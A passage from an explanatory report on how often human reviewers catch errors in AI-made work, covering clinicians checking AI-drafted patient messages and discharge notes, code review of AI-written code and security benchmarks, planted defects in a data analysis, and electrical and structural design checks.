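Points and vetoes have no effect on an error that nobody notices. Several medical studies measure how many errors clinicians notice when they check a model's draft before it reaches the patient or the medical record. These clinicians are reviewers rather than expert graders. In practice they have more reason to be careful than a grader, since a patient may depend on the result, but they have far less time. GDPval's graders spent nearly two hours on a new task, while doctors in one of the studies below typically spent about half a minute on a discharge note.

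### Four faulty replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help answer questions that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Joshua Biro, Jessica Handley and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox, each with an AI-written reply to edit and send. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that four of the replies contained errors that the researchers knew about.

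One reply misspelt a medicine's name, which may only confuse the patient but could also lead them to the wrong drug if two names are similar. Another reply gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, which could leave someone less well protected.

The other two errors were omissions, and much more dangerous. In one, the patient described urgent signs of a possible blood clot and the reply missed them. A clot that travels to the lungs can kill. OwnYourAI's *Leveraging AI in Patient Portal Messaging* describes the other, in which a parent wrote about a child with vomiting, excessive thirst and urination problems. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Without prompt treatment, the child can fall into a coma and die. The draft suggested a stomach virus and a follow-up if the vomiting continued. The error is hard to see because that would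 be sensible advice for most vomiting children.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Five physicians (25%) caught the ketoacidosis. With only 20 physicians, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 49%, but even at 49%, most doctors would miss it.

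In a survey afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

The result is hard to apply to a real clinic for two reasons. The physicians did not have full patient records, and no control group answered the messages without AI. Coconote's *AI in Patient Portal Messaging* (2025), a set of notes on the paper, lists both among the study's limitations. The missing records probably matter little for the ketoacidosis case, because the warning signs were in the message itself. The lack of a control group matters more, because some doctors would surely have missed the same signs when writing their own replies, and the study didn't measure how many.

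A larger set of messages from real use hints at which faults doctors notice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 messages with AI drafts, of which clinicians had used 132 and discarded the rest. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. The used drafts less often had faults such as the wrong name in the greeting, another patient's data or an incomplete answer. But failure to escalate care, the same kind of error as in the ketoacidosis message, was 1.1 percentage points more common in them. This is weak evidence by itself, because the difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 used drafts, and clinicians may have repaired them before sending.

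### Discharge records from an emergency department

Biro and colleagues tested four particular errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial from October 2026 that instead followed the errors a model happened to make in documents for real patients. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts that a clinician reviewed and signed.

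The clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%). Medical shorthand is often ambiguous. In a well-known example from outside the trial, "D/C" can mean "discharge" or "discontinue", so a model that expands "D/C meds" wrongly could turn a list of medicines to take at home into a list of medicines to stop.

The gap between 18 and 6 is unlikely to be due to chance, at least if the errors were independent. If the model misread the same abbreviation in several charts, the 22 errors would count as fewer than 22 separate tests. The comparison is still unusually clean, because both rates come from the same department, model and review process.

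The raters judged none of the discrepancies in either group's final records to be seriously consequential, including the 16 wrong expansions that got through. But the trial was far too small to rule out rare, severe errors. Finding none in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would be 1,000 records a year in a department that discharges 20,000 children.

Most doctors also caught invented content in a simulation at a hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then, after an hour's break, by editing AI drafts. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted these details, and the one who didn't was the least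 experienced.

That is a single error, and the physicians had already written a note for the same case that day, which must have made the nonexistent splint easier to spot. But they took a median of only 32 seconds to finish an AI-assisted note, so the five probably didn't study the note for long before catching it.

Song and colleagues also found omissions in six of the 50 drafts. To judge how much these mattered, they checked whether the physicians' handwritten versions included the missing items. In 21 of 36 notes (58%), they didn't. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were not safety-critical, which is plausible, though doctors also leave out important things. The researchers didn't check whether the physicians restored the missing items when editing the AI drafts, so the audit gives no detection rate for omissions.

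### How much does review improve a document?

Human review sometimes removes most of the errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 57 studies of AI-assisted clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of notes made by speech recognition. If these are shares of notes with at least one such error, review cleared about seven in eight affected notes.

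This figure probably comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of dictation in which professional transcriptionists also took part, so clinicians were not responsible for all the corrections. Dictation errors may also be easier to find than a language model's errors. When software mishears a word, the sentence often stops making sense, and the doctor reading it knows what he or she said. A language model's mistakes usually appear in fluent sentences that the doctor never spoke.

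A small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital compared three ways of writing the same documents. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, gave 17 physicians in the eye department six simulated patient records. Eight physicians edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Specialists who didn't know how each document had come about then rated its overall quality out of 10:

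| | AI draft, edited by a physician | Physician alone | AI draft, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Review evidently improved the drafts. The edited drafts also scored higher than the physicians' own work, but in the main analysis this difference was statistically significant only for the letters. A single specialist rated each case, and the ratings measured overall quality, so a document can gain two points for better language and still contain an error.

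Editing an AI's draft doesn't always improve it. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing the AI's draft themselves and sometimes by telling the AI what to change. Telling the AI what to change took less effort but introduced new errors. A reviewer who works this way has to recheck the whole draft after each instruction, including the parts that were already right.

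### Fewer edits, more errors left over

The clearest evidence against judging review by the number of changes comes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's own clinicians and one by a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in training) edited the summaries without being told who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read each patient's chart and three minutes to improve each summary. Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions, with two comparisons per patient.

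Residents changed 31.5% of the text in the average AI summary and 44.8% in the average physician summary. The senior doctors found the edited AI summaries clearly more complete. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in confabulations (invented or erroneous entries). They judged the physician's version freer of them in 52 comparisons and the AI's in 19. So the AI summaries, which residents had edited less, ended up with more errors. The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the physician, and nobody assessed whether the errors could have harmed a patient.

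One possible explanation is that the AI summaries started with more errors. Another is that the residents checked them less thoroughly. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations or give a detection rate. Small and colleagues mention the prompt, the study design and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, as possible causes. They also acknowledge that three minutes may have been too short.

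The tool also used older models that couldn't take in a whole chart, so it worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small says each fact in an AI summary now links to the clinical note it came from, so a doctor can check it quickly. That should help with invented and distorted facts, but it won't help with omissions, since a missing fact has no link.

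Why is the amount of editing such a poor guide? The NYU Langone team calculated it as

$$E=\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where *a* is the draft, *b* is the edited version, |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths in characters, and *d*(*a*,*b*) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

Suppose a 2,000-character summary, about as long as the AI drafts in that study, tells the patient with arthritis to take methotrexate daily. Changing "daily" to "weekly" takes four single-character edits, so *E* is 0.2%. A resident who makes only that correction may save a life, but judging by *E*, they did almost no reviewing. *E* would be about 33% for a resident who rewrote a third of the text for style and left "daily" unchanged.

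Real reviewers do make edits of this second kind. In Biro and colleagues' study, eight of the 20 physicians (40%) sent the ketoacidosis reply unedited, five fixed it, and seven edited the draft but still left out the danger. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left nearly three quarters of the wrong abbreviations uncorrected, so a hospital that tracked edits would have thought the review was diligent. Many edits have nothing to do with errors. Sharma and colleagues found that ophthalmologists often edited to adapt a generic answer to local practice and to what the patient expected.

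Even so, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that studies of AI replies to patients commonly measure edit distance and message length. To measure detection, someone has to check the draft against the patient's record to find its errors, then see which of them remain in the version the clinician approved. Yesil recommends that hospitals routinely compare unedited drafts with final records, which would at least show what clinicians left unchanged.

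### How many errors do doctors make themselves?

Doctors' documents contain errors too, so an AI draft with three mistakes may be no worse than the document it replaces. The most detailed comparison, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, comes from the University of California, San Francisco. In it, 22 senior doctors reviewed AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. They listed each error and rated its potential harm from 0 to 7. No clinician had corrected the AI summaries first.

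*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports an average of 2.91 errors per AI summary and 1.82 per physician summary. The average error was about equally harmful in both. Six of the AI's errors (about one in 50) and five of the physicians' (about one in 36) scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Raters scored the overall potential for harm at 0.84 for the AI summaries and 0.36 for the physicians', both low on a seven-point scale.

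The same reviewers gave the two kinds of summary similar marks for quality, 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5, and showed no clear preference between them. A side-by-side evaluation would therefore have found little difference, even though the reviewers found 60% more errors in one set. Both error totals are minimums because they include only the errors that the reviewers found.

Reviewers would have to correct roughly 37% of the AI's errors, and add none, to reduce them from 2.91 per summary to the physicians' 1.82. The clinicians in the paediatric trial corrected a much larger share of unsupported additions but a smaller share of abbreviations. This estimate is only a guide, because it combines data from different hospitals and counts a trivial error the same as a fatal one. But it suggests that mediocre review could reduce the number of errors in an AI summary to a doctor's level while leaving most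 of the few potentially fatal ones uncorrected.

Other comparisons have mixed results. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in AI-written summaries of simulated primary care records and 12 in clinician-written ones. In one subtle error, the AI wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. The doctor had actually increased it because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. Only a reader who checked the full record would notice the error.

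Results were worse for acute poisoning. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records written by AI models and by physicians, and found that a significantly higher proportion of the AI-written records were high-harm. But one of the models, DeepSeek, did better than the physicians at pulling together the features of a case and listing alternative diagnoses.

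### Which errors get through?

The studies with usable counts give these detection rates:

| Error | Setting | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | Paediatric discharge records | 18 of 22 errors |
| Splint and dressing that nobody applied | Simulated discharge notes | 5 of 6 doctors |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | Paediatric discharge records | 6 of 22 errors |
| Misspelt medicine | Simulated patient messages | 5–7 of 20 doctors |
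| Outdated vaccine advice | Simulated patient messages | 5–7 of 20 doctors |
| No response to signs of a blood clot | Simulated patient messages | 5–7 of 20 doctors |
| No response to signs of ketoacidosis | Simulated patient messages | 5 of 20 doctors |

The table doesn't really support the idea that omissions are harder to catch than errors of commission. In the patient messages, doctors missed the misspelt medicine and the outdated advice, both visible on the page, about as often as the two omissions. A better explanation may be that doctors notice a statement when it conflicts with something they already know about the patient. An invented splint creates such a conflict, but a wrong expansion doesn't, because it looks like a tidier version of what a colleague wrote.

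Omissions could still do more damage in total because they are more common. O'Kane and colleagues cite rates for notes that AI tools write from recorded conversations: 1.47% of sentences in the notes were hallucinated, and the notes omitted clinically relevant content from 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts. Evaluators classed 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected.

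Major omissions can outnumber major hallucinations, even though hallucinations look like the bigger problem at first, because a transcript is usually much longer than the note. For a hypothetical consultation with 250 sentences in the transcript and 50 in the note, these rates imply about 0.3 major hallucinations and 1.4 major omissions. If reviewers then correct most of the hallucinations but few of the omissions, nearly all the remaining serious errors will be omissions.

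Wrong doses are the biggest gap in this evidence. The table has no detection rate for them, and the studies of messages and discharge notes stop when the doctor approves the document, so they don't measure whether a pharmacist would have caught a wrong dose later. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revise names, medication doses and details of tests, but a study of edits can't measure how many wrong doses they missed.

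Knowing how often clinicians follow AI advice also does little to show how many errors they catch. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* looked at a system that commented on clinicians' decisions in African primary care. In response to the comments, clinicians made no changes in 62% of encounters, minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%. In one case, a clinician improved a prescription by adjusting a two-year-old's dose of cetirizine, an allergy medicine, to suit the child's age. To learn whether clinicians also reject bad doses, researchers would have to count the bad doses the system suggested and check how clinicians responded to each.

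Until somebody measures how often clinicians catch wrong doses, the abbreviation result is probably a better guide than the result for invented content. A wrong dose typically has the right drug, a familiar unit and a believable number, so it looks like an ordinary line of the plan. O'Kane and colleagues describe a similar error from orthodontics, in which speech recognition changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that, but a clinician would much more easily miss a twofold error in the dose of a drug they seldom prescribe.

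## Do reviewers catch dangerous flaws in AI-written code and data analyses?

Software gets more automatic checking than a discharge note does. Before anyone reads a change to a program, tests usually run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests catch many ordinary mistakes, but they are a poor way to find a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, because they check specified behaviour and a vulnerability lies outside the specification.

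Suppose a company's website lets customers download their invoices, and an AI system writes this function for it:

```
def download(name):
    return open("/srv/invoices/" + name, "rb").read()
```

A programmer tests the function with an invoice that exists, one that doesn't, and one with a space in its name. All three tests pass, since the missing invoice produces an error as it should. But in a file path, `..` means "go up one folder", so a visitor who asks for `../payroll/salaries.xlsx` gets the company's payroll. The same trick works for any other file that the program has permission to read. Programmers call this flaw *path traversal*.

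A test that passes only if the program refuses a request for the payroll file would expose the flaw, but only a programmer who had already thought of the attack would write it. Test suites therefore have the same weakness as the heating controller rubric, which left out safe separation.

Repairs can go wrong in the same way. The programmer might add a check that the full path, after the dots are resolved, starts with `/srv/invoices`. That blocks the payroll request but allows `../invoices-old/2019.pdf`, because the neighbouring folder's path also starts with `/srv/invoices`. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) used a real flaw of this kind from a library for unpacking archives. Even with a perfect path check, customers could still read one another's invoices, because the function never checks who is making the request.

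### How much working code is insecure?

Researchers measure the problem by running two sets of tests on the same code. Functional tests check that it does what the request asked for, and security tests attack it. The useful result is the gap between two shares:

$$\text{gap}=\text{share that works}-\text{share that works and is secure}$$

Security tests alone would mislead, because a program that does nothing passes all of them.

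In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they removed the function, file or larger section containing the vulnerable code and had AI agents rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and resisted the attack for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on this combined measure.

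Every agent scored at least 48 points lower for security than for function, and at least about two thirds of its working solutions were insecure. These minimums come from pairing the lowest function score with the highest security score among the agents. Taking more turns didn't make the code safer. The agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as the rule in the invoice example that customers may see only their own invoices.

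An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, had a similar result. Its 186 tasks were based on features that human programmers had once written insecurely. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. Hints about the type of weakness to avoid made the code more secure but lowered the share of tasks with working code by about seven percentage points.

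The gap is smaller when the model has to write only one short function. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 119 such tasks, with 100 attempts per model on each task. Among the newest flagship models, the gap for a single attempt ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | AI system | Works | Works and is secure | Gap |
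|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes (Zhao and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 45 points |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark (Wu and colleagues) | Six agents | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% | At least 48 points |
| CWEval (Santos de Moura and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 points |

Newer models write safer code. OpenAI's gap fell from 30 points with GPT-4o to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the improvement is uneven, and path traversal is one of the weaknesses that persist. On path traversal tasks, at least half of the working solutions were insecure for all of the newest models except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only a few tasks tested each weakness, so this result may not hold for path traversal in general.

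Some newer models also introduced flaws that their predecessors had avoided. In one task that called for a text search, older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search, while the newest ones treated the user's search term as a *regular expression*, a pattern written in a small language for describing text. This makes the search more powerful, but an attacker can submit a pattern that keeps the computer busy for a very long time. A reviewer might well think the newer version is better.

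These percentages don't apply to AI-written code in general, because Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that human programmers had already got wrong, and Wu's team favoured the hardest of the public cases. *Secure Coding with AI* (Sami, 2025) examined 2,315 pieces of GPT-written code from real exchanges with developers and found 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, or about 2% of the pieces. That share is low partly because much ordinary code never handles anything an attacker could use, and partly because scanners and manual inspection will have missed some flaws. The study also found that AI-written code was about as likely as developers' code to contain security flaws. Three AI reviewers each detected 44 to 46 of the 56 vulnerabilities.

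### How many reviewers find a planted vulnerability?

If tests miss a vulnerability, the next safeguard is usually *code review*, in which another programmer reads the change before it becomes part of the product. Two online experiments with human-written code provide a baseline for how well this works. In both, most participants had at least three years' professional experience, and the researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about security.

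In the first study, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. One version was open to SQL injection, the attack on the login page described earlier. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

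Of the 80 reviewers who got the first version, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection flaw. Only 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing range check. Both flaws come from trusting user input, and a similar check would fix either. Reviewers probably found the injection flaw more often because textbooks commonly cover it, whereas they had to work out for themselves how someone might abuse a negative number.

The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let them look again. Another 13 found the injection flaw and another seven found the missing range check, which raised the shares who found each to 81% and 32%. Still, 60 of the 146 reviewers hadn't found the flaw in their code. Eight who didn't notice the missing range check had mistaken an ordinary bug, also planted by the researchers, for the vulnerability.

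A warning that a flaw exists is more than a real reviewer gets. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tried more realistic help on 150 reviewers. The new change, 160 lines for registering users on a website, had two planted vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can now break quickly. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups:

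| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction raised the average detection rate for the two flaws from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received it as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

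Many of the uninstructed reviewers had been looking for something other than security flaws. One said they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The only one who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about that mistake.

The checklists, however, had no measurable benefit. This is surprising because both contained items that pointed to the planted flaws, and the shorter one left out everything irrelevant to the change. Reviewers had to work through the items one by one, much as an expert grader works through a rubric, yet more than half still missed the logged password. So people, too, can miss a flaw even when a criterion points to it. But with about 40 reviewers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

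Lack of knowledge probably explains part of this. Among reviewers who had the security instruction but no checklist, those who missed MD5 mostly said they didn't know enough about it. Telling reviewers to look for security problems doesn't teach them which cryptographic methods are obsolete.

These experiments don't provide a false alarm rate, because every participant reviewed faulty code. Reviewers who look harder for vulnerabilities may also flag more sound code, which would matter to a team that reviews hundreds of changes a week.

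### Does the baseline apply to AI-written code?

Length is one reason to expect worse results. The planted flaws were in changes of 137 to 160 lines. When Wu and colleagues' agents had to write whole files, the original code they were replacing had a median length of 480 lines, or 2,480 for the largest type of task. A reviewer with the same amount of time would have to read much faster.

Suspicion of AI could also bias reviewers against code they believe an AI wrote. Iannone and colleagues showed 79 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two possible repairs, and asked them to choose the better repair. AI models had written both, but after participants chose, the researchers told them that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them change their minds. Some switched to the supposedly human repair, and a few admitted to the bias, though most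 ignored the supposed authorship.

That study measured preference, so it doesn't show how well reviewers find flaws. Both repairs worked, so participants had no dangerous repair to catch. They also favoured repairs that came with a clear explanation of how the vulnerability was removed, but an insecure repair can come with a clear explanation too.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Some newer benchmarks try to include human reviewers' judgement in the score. In open-source software, *maintainers* decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular coding benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

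The coding company Cognition made this decision the standard for its FrontierCode benchmark, in which each task is a real issue in an open-source project. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gives the central question as "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change). The criteria are correctness, test quality, staying within the task's scope, style, and following the project's standards. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the agent's change is graded with hidden tests and a rubric written by the project's maintainers.

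This standard would detect the flaw in the invoice function only if a hidden test tried the attack or a maintainer had written a criterion about it. Otherwise, the function could get full marks. Security isn't among the five qualities that Cognition lists for the original version. Epoch AI's description of the version 1.1 rubric includes "regression safety", but that means existing features keep working after the change. Maintainers can still treat security as part of correctness, and some presumably do in projects that handle passwords or payments.

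The larger problem is that maintainers also merge vulnerabilities. The SusVibes tasks come from real projects that accepted insecure code and fixed it only later, so these flaws had already passed the "would a maintainer merge it" test. FrontierCode scores are therefore good evidence of whether AI-written code meets a working project's standards, but weak evidence of whether it is safe from attack.

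### Eight planted defects in a data analysis

Data analyses combine code with written claims about the results, so a reviewer has to check that the two agree. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, tested this with 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering.

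The participants reviewed an AI's plan for analyzing whether employees' use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was related to the time they spent on meetings and email. They then reviewed the analysis notebook, a document that mixes code, results and explanation. They had half an hour for both reviews and couldn't use AI. In the instructions, the researchers asked whether the plan and the notebook were good, without mentioning that they had planted eight defects.

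Five defects were visible in the text of both documents. The other three were only in the notebook, and finding them required comparing a claim or picture with the code or numbers behind it.

| Planted defect | Caught in either document | In the plan | In the notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible in the text** | | | |
| Leaves out employees who never used Copilot | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 | 5 |
| Measures adoption by active days alone | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 | 8 |
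| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 | 9 |
| Presents correlations to managers as a bar chart | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 | 4 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a finding | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 | 2 |
| **Found only by checking the evidence** | | | |
| Chart axis makes tiny correlations look large | 3 of 20 (15%) | – | 3 |
| Code doesn't do what the text claims | 0 of 20 | – | 0 |
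| Write-up never states that the result was close to zero | 0 of 20 | – | 0 |

The average detection rate was 51% for defects visible in the text and 5% for those that required checking the evidence. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because participants had two chances to catch the first kind and only one to catch the second. In the notebook alone, the averages were 28% and 5%. The fair figure for visible defects may lie between 28% and 51%, since someone who had already criticised the plan for leaving out non-users might not have repeated the point in the notebook.

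The last defect would mislead a reader most. The correlations were about −0.005, so Copilot use had practically no relationship with meetings or email. The write-up explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean but never mentioned that there was practically no correlation. Each sentence was reasonable by itself, and the number was in the output, but nobody compared the text with the number. In the other defect that everyone missed, the text described a data-cleaning step that the code didn't perform.

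Zero catches among 20 participants is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%. All the participants came from one company, only eight counted as experts in data science, and a single researcher decided what counted as a catch. None of the defects could injure anyone, but the same kinds could occur in an analysis of a drug's side effects, where a missing cleaning step or an unstated result could matter a great deal.

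In another part of the study, the same people had half an hour to build an analysis with an AI agent. The task was to predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so any solution had to invent that information, and the task description stated this.

Without guidance, the agent tended to build a circular model. For example, it might label employees who worked long evenings as leavers, then use their evening hours to "predict" who would leave. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate on these labels without providing any information about who really leaves. Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11, including four experts, submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. A hospital's model for predicting which patients will deteriorate could have the same flaw, and its high accuracy would encourage staff to rely on it.

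Only two participants, both experienced data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided the problem. One of the designers asked the agent to check its work with the question "Does this MVP prototype include all of these requirements?" The notebook got full marks for completeness, although its model was circular.

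## Are unsafe circuits, structural designs and safety procedures caught in review?

No known study measures how often experts catch hazards in AI-made schematics, structural designs or safety procedures. Most recent tests of AI in these fields use a program to grade the work, and few count dangerous errors separately from harmless ones. The evidence about human reviewers comes from one study of AI-made schematics, some experiments on checking engineering calculations, accident investigations and a survey of workers.

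### One designer and 300 schematics

*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring expert review. A model writes a schematic as code, a program checks it for faults, and the model gets up to four attempts. The faults include unconnected pins and links between circuits that should be isolated.

To test the program, the researchers had a designer with more than ten years' experience pass or fail 300 of the schematics. The program had passed half of them. The designer saw the request, the code and the drawing, but not the program's verdict or the name of the model.

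| | Designer passed | Designer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program passed | 140 | 10 |
| Program failed | 4 | 146 |

Zou and colleagues treated the designer's verdicts as correct, and by that standard the program wrongly passed ten schematics and wrongly failed four. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.4's schematics passed the program's checks 94.0% of the time, which the researchers lowered to 87.3% to correct for wrong passes.

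Because the study treats the designer's verdicts as correct, it also can't measure what the designer missed. If we assume instead that every schematic the program failed was faulty, the designer caught 146 of 150, or 97%. That is much higher than most of the detection rates from medicine and software. But it covers only faults simple enough for a program to find, and the designer may have failed some of those schematics for other reasons. Any hazard that both missed would be among the 140.

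The designer gave only one verdict per schematic, so a circuit that could electrocute someone counts the same as one that won't switch on.

### What electrical checks catch and miss

Software for drawing circuit schematics usually includes an *electrical rule check*. This program reads the drawing as a list of parts, pins and connections, where each pin has a type, such as input, output or power. It looks for combinations that make no sense, such as an unconnected pin, two outputs wired together, or a chip without a power supply.

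Suppose a designer puts an ordinary 63-volt capacitor across the 230-volt mains, where the circuit needs a type made to withstand mains voltage and to fail without catching fire. Both pins of the capacitor are connected, so the design passes the rule check. A simulation may also miss the mistake, because simple models treat a capacitor as ideal and include no breakdown voltage. A rule comparing each part's rating with the voltage across it would find the mistake, but only if someone writes that rule and the file records both numbers.

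Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRCY* that a rule check can confirm that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the circuit the manufacturer specifies. To check that, a reviewer has to compare the schematic with the parts' datasheets. A moderately complex board can have hundreds of parts, and a single datasheet can exceed 100 pages. Dumont and colleagues work for AllSpice, which makes an AI tool for this job, and they report no detection rates for it.

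Simulation catches some faults that a rule check can't, such as a voltage that rises too high at startup. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) used both methods to grade models on 300 circuit board designs taken from real projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the six models, had an average pass rate of 78% on the rule checks and 68% in simulation, but only 8.15% of its designs were correct overall. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap shows that a high average pass rate is weak evidence that a whole board is sound.

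Qiu and colleagues required designs to avoid short circuits and damaging voltages, but their result counts these hazards together with ordinary faults. Their simulations also test for damage to the circuit rather than danger to the user. The heating controller with no safe separation would probably pass a simulation unless someone included a wall outlet with live and neutral swapped.

Whether a connection is dangerous can depend on the exact product. A 9-volt supply is within the permitted range for the Arduino Due but well above the 5.5-volt maximum for the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010. Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ElecSafety*, asked six small open-weight models to label proposed operations on such boards as safe, hazardous or impossible to determine. They took the correct labels from manufacturers' documents.

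The best result was 69.5% accuracy, from a model that had the board's rules in its prompt. Answering "hazardous" every time would have scored 48%. When an AI grader checked 216 of the explanations, only 29 applied the relevant limit properly, so many of the correct labels had faulty reasons. These models are much weaker than current leading ones. Overall accuracy also counts approving a dangerous connection the same as rejecting a safe one, although the first mistake is usually much worse.

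### What a structural analysis program checks

A structural analysis program calculates how a frame or beam responds to the loads an engineer enters. Suppose a roof beam spans 6 metres and carries 8 kilonewtons per metre, including snow and its own weight. The greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load is trying to bend the beam, is

$$M=\frac{wL^2}{8}=\frac{8\times 6^2}{8}=36\text{ kN m}$$

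If the beam can resist 50 kN m, the program reports that it is at 72% of capacity. But suppose the building will also have a water tank weighing about 30 kN on the roof, over the middle of the beam. The tank adds 30 × 6/4 = 45 kN m, which brings the total to 81 kN m, or 162% of capacity. If nobody enters the tank's weight, the program correctly calculates the moment from the other loads, correctly compares it with the limit, and still reports 72%.

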